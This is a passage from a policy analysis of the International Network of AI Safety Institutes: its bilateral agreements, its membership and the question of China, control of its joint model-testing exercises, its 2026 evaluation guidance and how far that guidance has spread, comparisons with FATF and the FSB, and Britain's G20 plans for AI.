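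The American institute meanwhile widened its own access by reaching testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and it renegotiated its earlier agreements, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain's partners have more reason to be cautious, because what they learn about American models through Britain depends on decisions by the British and American governments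 as well as the company.

### What outsiders can count

Only the British and American institutes have a substantial public record of bilateral cooperation. According to Anthropic, the British institute shared its test results for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute. The two then tested two unreleased models and, much later, Kimi K3. This went beyond their memorandum, which required at least one joint test on a public model. But both institutes had unusually good access to companies, so their success is weak evidence that other pairs, such as Canada and South Korea, will exchange anything as valuable.

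The agreements of 2026 are too recent to judge. By early December, Britain's memorandum with Australia was a little over six months old, Canada's with South Korea was five months old, and the renewed partnership between Britain and Canada was less than two months old. Almost everything the governments have published about them describes plans.

Institutes may have shared findings privately despite the lack of published results. Outsiders cannot tell whether a confidential channel is being used, and the most valuable exchanges, such as a warning about a new way to make a weapon, are the least likely to become public. How little is known about staff exchanges is more revealing, because governments like to announce them and have little reason to keep them secret. The return to "exploring" them in the British and Canadian text is therefore fairly good evidence that few took place.

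Institutes could make their cooperation easier to judge, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing each year how many staff they exchanged, how many models both tested before release, how many confidential reports they sent each other, and how long each report took to arrive. These figures would not measure the quality of the reports, and an institute could inflate them by sending trivial ones. But they would distinguish an active partnership from a dormant one. Britain and Canada could start by reporting on the secondments they announced in 2024.

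## Who is admitted to small groups and who decides within them

Two countries can start to cooperate as soon as both agree to. A small group also has to choose its members, agree on how to make decisions and divide the work. The Network has published little about how it does this. In November 2024 NIST called the ten founders "initial members", which implied that others might join, and left governance details for the founders to discuss at their first meeting.

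### What another member adds and costs

Adan and colleagues point out that a new member can bring money, staff and facilities. It also gives the group a better claim to speak for the world. CSIS adds that developing countries might notice risks that current members and their companies have missed. But a new member may have few specialists or weak cybersecurity, and it is one more government that has to agree.

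How much a new member slows the group depends mainly on how far its views differ from the others'. If each of ten members accepts a proposed text with probability 0.95, all ten accept it about 60% of the time. Adding an eleventh member like the rest lowers that to 57%, while adding one that accepts only half of such texts lowers it to 30%.

A group can sometimes get what a new member country would offer without admitting that country. India is not in the Network, but the July 2025 exercise covered Hindi and Telugu because the Singaporean and Canadian institutes took on those languages. They probably knew less about fraud in India than an Indian institute would have. Adan and colleagues also think it could be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to qualify. They would let regional institutes represent many countries, as the EU AI Office does.

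CSIS recommends requiring a country to show enough expertise and capacity to contribute before it can join. The founders did not apply a strict version of this requirement to themselves. CSIS noted in 2024 that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set up an institute, yet both became founding members. For Kenya, the founders may have cared more about including an African member than about whether it had an established institute.

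### China's absence

Individual Chinese experts attended some of the Network's first meetings in San Francisco, but China has never been a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists three explanations for this that observers discussed in private. Beijing may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute that nobody then invited.

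The lack of a Chinese counterpart to an AI safety institute no longer fully explains China's absence from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In February 2025 China presented such a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which brings together eight existing research institutions and offered to represent China in dealings with institutes abroad. Neither China nor the Network appears to have announced a Chinese application to join.

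The main argument for admitting China is that its developers build some of the most capable models, so their precautions affect everyone. Contact may also strengthen the position of people in China who worry about AI risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small group of Chinese scientists raised these risks in the late 2010s, and the presence of leading Chinese figures at forums such as Bletchley helped make them a legitimate policy concern in China.

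The security argument against admitting CnAISDA is that a rival could use some of the techniques testers exchange to improve its own systems. CnAISDA's members are all subject to state supervision, so the Network would have to assume that whatever they learned could reach the Chinese government. American companies might then give the other institutes less access. Domestic politics is also an obstacle. TIME reported that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, warned the founding meeting in a recorded message against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road".

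Leaving China out does limited harm to the Network's testing, because members can test Chinese models once they are public, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. The greater harm is that the Network loses any influence over what Chinese developers do before release.

It is harder to say whether exclusion pushes China towards rival groups. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) complains of an "exclusive small circle", and a consultant quoted in AP's *China’s Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) sees China's new cooperation organisation as a response to an American-led group. Both comments concern Pax Silica, not the Network.

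As a middle course, Adan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that China could join without a vote, or that the Network could invite particular Chinese institutions and scientists to single projects. If a project went badly, the cooperation would end with it. They suggested inviting Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside a Chinese ministry. All three later joined CnAISDA, so inviting them now would look more like inviting China itself.

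Marking answers in Mandarin would be a fairly safe first project for partially including China. Human markers and automatic judges disagreed unusually often on them in July 2025, and Chinese markers might be able to explain why. If the models were open-weight and the tools simulated, the markers would see little that they could not obtain anyway. But partial inclusion is easiest on subjects where China's participation matters least for safety, and this project would do nothing to stop the theft or misuse of a dangerous model.

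### A proposal for three tiers

This middle course was part of a wider plan by Adan and colleagues to divide the Network into three kinds of member.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | Vote; lead working groups; use all shared resources | Take part in all activities; help run the Network, for instance by hosting meetings; keep strong cybersecurity |
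| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning, or that core members hesitate to work with closely | Join working groups; use some resources; observe decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups; share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | Join particular groups or projects; use some resources | Give expert advice; support public engagement |

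A small secretariat would organise the work. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would have permanent places in it, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation.

The Network does not seem to have adopted anything like this. The UK government's announcement of December 2025 and AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting both list ten members and mention no tiers, votes or admission rules. As coordinator, Britain may do some of a secretariat's work.

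Tiers would have formalized the inequalities among the Network's members. Kenya had no established institute in 2024, so under these criteria it might have joined as an associate without a vote. Instead it joined on the same formal terms as the United States. CSIS described the arrangement at the time as equal by default, with members acting by consensus or choosing which activities to join. Under the CSIS plan to give more say to members that contribute more, Kenya would have little influence for years if only money, staff and computing power counted as contributions, but it would have more if local knowledge of fraud also counted.

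### Who controlled the joint tests

Members with equal status can have unequal control over the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (November 2026) examines who controlled the Network's three joint exercises. Its lead author, Sumaya Nur Adan, also led the work on the three-tier proposal.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is control over what to test and how. Its strongest form includes setting the rules of the test, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer. A weaker form covers only the tasks, data or languages that fit within someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs.

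They made one record for each institute in each exercise. Ten institutes and three exercises would give 30 records, but the United States took no part in the third exercise, which leaves 29. They coded each record from the published reports and summaries:

1. **Design.** The institute led the exercise or one of its parts, created something new (such as tasks or its own variation of the test), did only language work or analysis, or had no recorded role.
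2. **Running models.** The institute ran the main tests, ran tests of its own, or has no record of running any.
3. **Access.** The institute worked with the models directly or received results that another institute had produced.
4. **Overall role.** The first two answers decide this. An institute that led is a "lead". One that did not lead but ran models is "executing", and one with any other recorded role is "contributing". The rest are "undocumented".

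Each record also has a grade for the strength of its evidence. Three researchers coded the material separately and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

The next table gives each institute's role in each exercise. The added label "new parts" means the institute did not lead but designed something of its own, such as tasks or a variation of the test.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
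|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | Lead | Lead | Lead |
| Japan | Undocumented | Lead | Contributing |
| United States | Lead | Contributing | Did not take part |
| Australia | Undocumented | Executing, new parts | Executing, new parts |
| France | Undocumented | Contributing, new parts | Executing, new parts |
| South Korea | Undocumented | Contributing | Executing, new parts |
| EU AI Office | Undocumented | Contributing | Executing |
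| Kenya | Undocumented | Contributing | Contributing, new parts |
| Canada | Undocumented | Contributing | Contributing |

Seven of the 29 records have no documented role, all from the 2024 pilot, whose report names only its three leads. Of the other 22 roles, eight are leading, five are executing and nine are contributing. Institutes that led an exercise always ran models too. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office have no record of running models in February 2025 but did so in July. Only Canada and Kenya have no record of running models in any exercise.

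The two kinds of authority can combine in four ways. The researchers found three of these combinations in a parallel study of twelve African evaluation projects. They found the fourth, "execution without design", only in the joint tests.

| Configuration | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Sunbird AI in Uganda, which tested speech recognition in two African languages with a foundation grant |
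| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench, an African-led test set in 64 languages that relied on computing credits from Google and OpenAI |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in July 2025, which ran hacking tests that Britain had designed |
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | Kenya's institute in both 2025 exercises |

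In the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run a test as part of independence.

The word "extractive" is stronger than the evidence supports. It implies that others used Kenya's work and gave little back, but the records do not show what Kenya gained. Kenyan staff co-authored both reports, and Canada, which is not a poor country, was in nearly the same position.

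### Kenya's part

The American institute ran the Kiswahili questions in the 2024 pilot, and no document shows that Kenya had a role in analysing the results. In February 2025, Kenya's staff used Singapore's guide to mark the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis.

Kenya did more in July 2025, when its institute wrote ten new tasks, with simulated tools, on fraud, impersonation and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). France's was the only other non-lead institute to write new tasks. Kenya also translated and marked the Kiswahili tests and helped analyse the records of the hacking tests. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking guide. Of the four non-lead institutes that helped design that exercise, only Kenya's has no record of running models.

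Kenya was able to add M-Pesa fraud to the test, but it did not decide whether an agent that stops halfway through a fraud passes. Its part in the exercise also does not show that it could repeat the test. Suppose a company releases a new model and Kenya's central bank asks whether it would help criminals steal from M-Pesa users. The institute already has ten tasks and people who can mark the answers. It would also need access to the model, computing power, software for the simulated tools, permission to reuse the other institutes' tasks and freedom to publish the result. If it lacked any of these, it might have to wait for the next joint exercise.

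The public record shows that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but it does not show that the institute has its own computing power or a right to reuse the shared material. The researchers propose five conditions for a fair joint test. They judge that Kenya's role in July 2025 partly met three and failed a fourth, direct access to models and computing power. The fifth is that access terms be written down and last for several years, and no document shows that this condition was met.

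Some of what is missing may be cheap, so Kenya may already be able to repeat much of the test on released models. Running all 156 tasks once in Kiswahili on two agents takes 312 runs. Companies sell online access to many closed models, and Britain's Inspect software is free. Sunbird AI needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips for its study. Kenya could not buy access to a model before its release, but most of the Network's members probably lack that access too.

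### How far the records can be trusted

The researchers worked only from published documents, and the leads may have described their own work more fully than that of others. "None recorded" means that the reports mention no role, though an institute may still have had one. Because the pilot is mostly undocumented, nearly all the evidence about institutes that did not lead comes from two exercises five months apart.

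Two of the study's codes are questionable. It codes the United States as having a small part in the February 2025 exercise, on evidence it grades as low, but the Australian government's account omits the United States. It also codes Canada as running no models, although Seah and colleagues report that Canada's team tried a filter model on Telugu prompts in July 2025. The filter was an extra defence rather than one of the agents under test, but a looser reading of "tests of its own" would include it.

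The results only partly support the study's further suggestion that the automatic judges did worst in the languages of the participants with the least control. In February 2025 the judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, though Japan co-led that exercise. In July, Hindi was among the languages with the worst results, though Singapore, which led the exercise, was responsible for Hindi. Some languages may be harder for the judging models, whoever runs the test.

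The study and the 2024 proposal have the same lead author, which is a reason not to count them as independent opinions, but their recommendations differ. The proposal would reserve votes and full access for countries with established institutes. The study recommends that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

### Efficiency or dependence

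The best reply to the study is that dividing the work makes a small group efficient. CSIS recommended in 2024 that Britain, Singapore and the United States carry more of the work while Kenya and Australia contribute in specialised ways. If Singapore already has a working platform, Kenya gains little by building another, and Kenyan staff can instead write test tasks that nobody in Singapore could. Testing every language on one platform also makes the scores easier to compare.

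Japan's record supports this reply. Japan ran its own tests in February 2025, but there is no record of it running any in July, when it translated and marked instead. It is unlikely to have lost the ability in five months, so the change of role was probably a choice. Australia's record supports CSIS's further point that roles can shift as institutes mature, since Australia ran models in both 2025 exercises. Kenya's record fits either explanation.

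The researchers plan to interview participants about how they agreed on their roles, which could help distinguish dependence from specialisation. If Kenya asked to run the models and was refused, or wanted to but lacked the computing power, that would point to dependence. If its staff preferred to write tasks and knew they could run them elsewhere, the division was specialisation. Written rights to reuse the tasks and publish separate results would also make dependence less likely.

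A trial would give stronger evidence. The Network could give Kenya's institute the July 2025 tasks and a small budget, and let it choose a newer model, run the Kiswahili tests and publish the results without help. Singapore could run the same tests as a check. If Kenya managed it, the earlier division of work was mostly for convenience. If it did not, where it got stuck would show whether it most needed computing power, access to models, trained staff or permission.

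## Whether what a few agree on spreads and lasts

If Kenya's institute could repeat a joint test on its own, the Network's work would have spread to one of its members. Supporters of small groups expect such work to spread much further, because their case depends on other governments, standards bodies and larger forums adopting it. The Network published two agreed texts on testing in 2026, and their uptake can now be traced, but in early December the first was only ten months old and the second less than five.

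### What the ten members agreed

The members discussed good testing practice in San Diego in December 2025 and published the outcome on 13 February 2026 in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed on eight points. Testers should decide what a test is for before they begin, explain their methods so others can repeat the work, and match the test conditions to that purpose. They should check their results for faults, estimate the uncertainty, and describe each test separately. They should also make the main findings clear to non-specialists and consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures.

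Five questions stayed open:

- whether every test should start from a theory of how the ability in question could lead to harm;
- what to test first when money and staff are short;
- what to publish and what to withhold;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model.

Most trained testers would already accept the eight points. The open questions are harder because answering them could cost money, reveal secrets or require a view on which harms matter. The point about languages probably comes partly from the Network's joint tests, although the members did not say so.

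The second text, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more detailed but narrower. The network's members wrote it for third-party evaluators who assess models for businesses and governments. It covers existing tests that a program or another AI model can score.

To draw out a model's abilities, it recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, that might mean 4, 146 and 50. Adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score could raise that score without uncovering any more ability.

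This precaution makes the scores less precise. If the model gets about half the questions right, the sampling error is about 14 percentage points in either direction on 50 questions, compared with 7 on all 200. Two careful testers could therefore still report quite different scores. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and advise testers to report their uncertainty.

They also advise checking automatic judges against human marks on a sample of answers. In the February 2025 exercise, such a check showed that the judge had missed many of the harmful answers in Japanese.

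The guidance does not cover AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or how to interpret results. Two governments could therefore follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the company should release the model. Adan and colleagues would accept that gap, because they did not want the Network to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Network does not yet meet the standard Brookings set in 2024, which required agreement on risk thresholds.

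Some members have since answered the open questions individually. AISI reports that Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems and France's about priorities. France's institute advises identifying the decision a test will inform, starting with a light test, and going deeper only if it finds something. Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists the EU AI Office among the other authors in the series. Each post gives one institute's views, and the joint guidance still treats the question of priorities as open.

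### How far the guidance has travelled

The clearest example so far of two countries' work spreading to a larger group comes from the Network. For advice on examining test records, its joint guidance refers readers to a paper that the British and American institutes wrote together.

The Network took even more from the United States alone. The guidance refers about ten times to NIST AI 800-2, an American draft of what NIST calls "preliminary best practices". When the consensus points appeared in February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) claimed that they reflected many of the American institute's efforts. The guidance also draws on British and Singaporean advice. Such borrowing is sensible for a best-shot good, but an outsider could reasonably see the result as a largely American text that nine partners have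 endorsed.

There is much less evidence that the guidance has spread beyond the ten members. In May 2026 DSIT wrote that Britain's institute shares good practice from the Network with research bodies in the world's major economies, but it didn't name any. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents the guidance to Australian readers, but Australia helped to write the guidance. None of these announcements names an outside tester who uses it, though they came too early to show much either way.

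The Network's guidance could plausibly enter formal standards by two routes. The first is through NIST, which is preparing "zero drafts", full preliminary texts that it will submit to standards bodies run by the private sector. One of these drafts covers testing. Since the Network borrowed so much from NIST, some of the same advice could become a formal standard without the Network's name on it. NIST did not mention the Network when it described this work in May. The second route is for the members to submit the guidance directly to an international standards committee, but they have not announced a plan to do so.

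So far, law has influenced the guidance rather than the reverse. The guidance cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already required evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The EU AI Office could use the guidance when it judges whether a company's tests meet that requirement. Because the Office is both a member of the Network and a regulator, it is better placed than any other member to give the guidance practical effect.

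The second International AI Safety Report came out in early February 2026, shortly before the consensus points, so it could not have used them. The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, too early to use the completed guidance. That same day Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposed linking the Network's work with the UN panel's. Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and co-led the safety session at the UN's Geneva Dialogue, so she would probably have known if a strong link already existed. The panel's first full report, due in 2027, will be better evidence of whether the panel uses the Network's work.

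The Paris Call of November 2026 is the most promising case. Its signatories promised to draw on the Network's work in a common framework for evaluating models, and they include Bahrain and Norway, which the Network does not represent. The promise is only four weeks old, but if the signatories adopt the July guidance in that framework, that will be a clear example of a small group's work reaching other states.

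### Starting with the most committed states

A group may do better to settle its rules before it tries to spread them, so slow uptake is not necessarily a failure. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a group that begins with the most committed states and admits others later can reach deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the start.

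A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Seven states are considering a rule that gives outside testers a fixed number of weeks with each model before its release. Their preferred periods are 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 1 weeks. A state outside the agreement has no testing period. Each state will accept any period that is closer to its preference than zero is, which means anything up to twice its preferred period.

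If all seven states negotiate together and each has a veto, the state that prefers one week blocks anything longer than two. If the three most demanding states begin alone, they can settle on nine weeks. The states that prefer six and five weeks would rather have nine than none, so they join. They may then ask for a shorter period, but the founder that prefers ten weeks can veto the change. The result is nine weeks in five states, instead of two weeks in all seven.

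The length of the period also depends on the voting rule. If the five decided by simple majority, the two newcomers and the founder that prefers eight weeks could shorten it to eight weeks, which is still four times as long as the period all seven would have agreed on together.

The two least willing states never join, which matters much more for a weakest-link good than for a test method. The example also leaves out Barrett's free-riding problem, because each state wants testing for its own sake.

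The Network only partly matches this theory. It started small, but it has admitted no new members since 2024. Its guidance is voluntary, so the members have not yet built up a demanding commitment for newcomers to accept. Starting with committed states also works only while they stay committed. If the state that wanted ten weeks elected a government that wanted three, nine weeks would be worse for it than none, and it would have reason to leave.

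### Rules that latecomers did not write

Countries that join late may reject an agreement even when its terms suit them, because they had no part in writing it. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) expected resistance, especially from China, to standards written by the institutes of mostly rich, allied countries. Traditional standards bodies might also resist, because the institutes would take over some of their work.

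Fort compared three groups that could write safety standards. He rated the eleven signatories of the Seoul statement high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy. He rated a second group, either those signatories plus China or the United States and China alone, medium for speed and legitimacy and high for expertise. He rated the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC high for legitimacy but low for speed and expertise. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but they explain why Fort wanted to use each group for different standards.

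The institutes could give latecomers a say by writing a draft quickly and submitting it to the ISO/IEC committee, where countries outside the group could amend it before it became an international standard. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, and 26 observers. National delegations have equal votes. The drawback is that ISO standards normally come up for revision only every five years. A testing standard adopted in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, might not have been updated until 2026.

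Other countries might also copy the institutes' standards without any formal process. Fort calls this the "AISI effect", after the way EU rules often shape products sold elsewhere. Countries are more likely to copy methods than rules about harm. A Chinese laboratory could divide its test questions into three sets without making a political concession, but it would have more reason to object if the same countries also decided which answers were dangerous.

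American officials have made the technical work harder to present as neutral. NIST wrote in February that its institute takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That wording may help justify the Network in Washington, but it gives other governments a reason to distrust even a harmless document.

### How two financial bodies spread their rules

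The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, is the strongest example of a small group's rules spreading to almost every country. It grew from 16 members to 40 by 2023, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies rather than as members. China joined in 2007, 17 years after the founders wrote the first standards. A powerful country can therefore accept rules it did not help write, though it may take a long time.

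FATF applies pressure in steps. Assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and how well it enforces them. If they find serious gaps, the country normally gets time to close them. If it doesn't close them in time, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and monitor its progress against an action plan. Banks abroad may then check its payments more closely, which makes business slower and more expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

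This pressure has changed countries' laws more than how well they work in practice. FATF's own 2022 review found that 76% of countries had put its standards into law satisfactorily, up from 36% in 2012, but it rated the laws' practical effectiveness much lower. The early lists also support the latecomers' complaint, since none of the 23 countries and territories that FATF named as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001 was a member. FATF has since grey-listed members as well, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

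The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the model for Canada's proposed technology stability board, is a closer example of a body that grew in stages. The G7 set up a small forum on financial stability in 1999, and the G20 enlarged it and gave it a stronger mandate in 2009, after the financial crisis. The FSB's recommendations are not legally binding, but national regulators write them into rules for banks. Members also accept reviews by one another and assessments by the IMF and World Bank.

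| | FATF | FSB | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1989 | 2009 | 2024 |
| Members | 16 at first; 40 by 2023 | Authorities from 24 countries and the EU, plus international bodies | Nine states and the EU |
| Reach beyond members | More than 200 countries and territories committed to the standards | Regional groups that consult about 70 more countries and territories | Public guidance that anyone may use |
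| Review of members | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Public listing of countries | Regular lists | A 2011 list that named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative | None |
| Who can make failure costly | Banks and investors | National regulators and markets | Nobody so far |

The Network has no pass-or-fail standard for its members, no assessors, and no public list of members that fail. It could create all three fairly cheaply. For example, members could review whether each institute follows the July guidance and publish the findings.

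The banks' reaction would be harder to copy. Banks that ignore the risk of dealing with a country on FATF's list could face fines from their own regulators, so FATF does not have to punish the country itself. An AI group would need companies with a similar reason to act. Cloud providers could refuse to run a model whose developer had failed an agreed test, or insurers could charge its users more. They would be unlikely to do so consistently unless governments made them liable for the harm the model caused. An AI list would have to name developers as well as countries, since one country may have both careful and careless companies.

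Listing works poorly against the strongest states. FATF's 2016 evaluation rated the United States non-compliant on disclosing who really owns companies, but FATF did not grey-list it. In finance, that exception still left most of the world under pressure. In AI, the United States and China build most of the leading models, so exempting them would leave most of the problem unaddressed. Unlike the Network, the FSB at least has both countries as members.

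### New names and a narrower mandate

FATF and the FSB had years to build up their reviews. The Network may not have as long, because the United States, its most powerful founder, changed its approach within months of the first meeting. In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the renamed American institute to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the renaming as a pivot away from "safety". The next month the United States took no part in the third joint testing exercise, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*.

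The Network removed "safety" from its name that December. The UK government said the change reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and a stronger focus on the science of measurement. In May 2026 NIST also dropped the word from the name of its consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations.

The United States has continued to work in this field, although the name changes alone could suggest it was leaving. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting five months after missing the joint test, and its draft became the main basis for the July guidance. It also tested Kimi K3 with Britain in July 2026. NIST restarted a working group on chemical and biological security when it renamed the consortium. The published accounts do not explain why the United States missed the third exercise, but the reorganisation a month earlier may have been as much a reason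 as policy.

Cooperation has continued, as all ten members stayed, met in Seoul and finished the guidance. But their mandate seems narrower in practice. The founders' four areas of work included safety research and common ways to interpret results, while the two joint texts of 2026 are mostly about good practice in testing, and the July guidance explicitly excludes interpretation.

The members also appear to have moved from running joint tests to writing about how to run them, since they have published no joint exercise after July 2025. Guidance is cheaper to produce and less likely to embarrass a government or company. The institutes also learn less from it, because they only discover problems such as a mistranslated prompt or an unreliable judge by running tests.

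The narrower focus may have helped keep the United States in the group. An administration that rejects global governance of AI can defend measurement work as a way to spread American methods, which is how NIST presented it. If so, the Network has lasted partly by asking less of its members. That would be a reasonable exchange only if the technical work continues and other forums address what level of risk is acceptable.

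We will learn more from the next documents than from the names. AISI reports that the members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents, whose escapes and attacks caused much of the alarm of 2026. AISI described Britain as the coordinator for that year, so someone will have to lead the work in 2027.

### The British plan for the G20

Britain will host the G20 in 2027, and its government has presented the year as a chance to take AI rules from small groups to a larger one. The government's original announcement in November 2025, *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, emphasised growth, trade and investment and did not mention AI.

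Andy Burnham, who became UK prime minister in July 2026, changed the emphasis in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, promising to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he pointed to the small working groups the G20 formed after the 2008 financial crisis. He said those groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice.

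On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 compact on AI. Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa* lists four principles for the British approach:

- people should keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene when they malfunction;
- developers should be open about the risks;
- independent parties should verify how developers manage those risks;
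- countries should find ways to gain the benefits without ignoring the dangers.

The G20 would fill some of the Network's gaps by adding China, India, Brazil and other large states. Eight of the Network's ten members already belong to the G20. The exceptions are Singapore and Kenya, though Kenya is represented through the African Union. Most countries would still take part only through a regional union or not at all.

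The Network's work could help most with the third principle, since its July guidance is for independent testers. But verifying how a company manages risk would require tests of safeguards and agents, which that guidance doesn't cover. The G20 would also have to decide what results are acceptable, and the Network has offered no common answer to that question.

These are still British intentions and bind no other G20 member. The comparison with 2008 is optimistic, because governments then faced the same financial crisis and the United States supported a joint response. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected restraints on AI hours before Burnham's UN speech. The G20 normally decides by consensus, so Trump's government could block a compact or reduce it to general statements.

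The G20 leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. Britain could ask a working group to begin with testing methods, on which the Network has already written a text, while leaders negotiate the rest. If the G20 endorsed that text, China would for the first time have accepted something the Network wrote.
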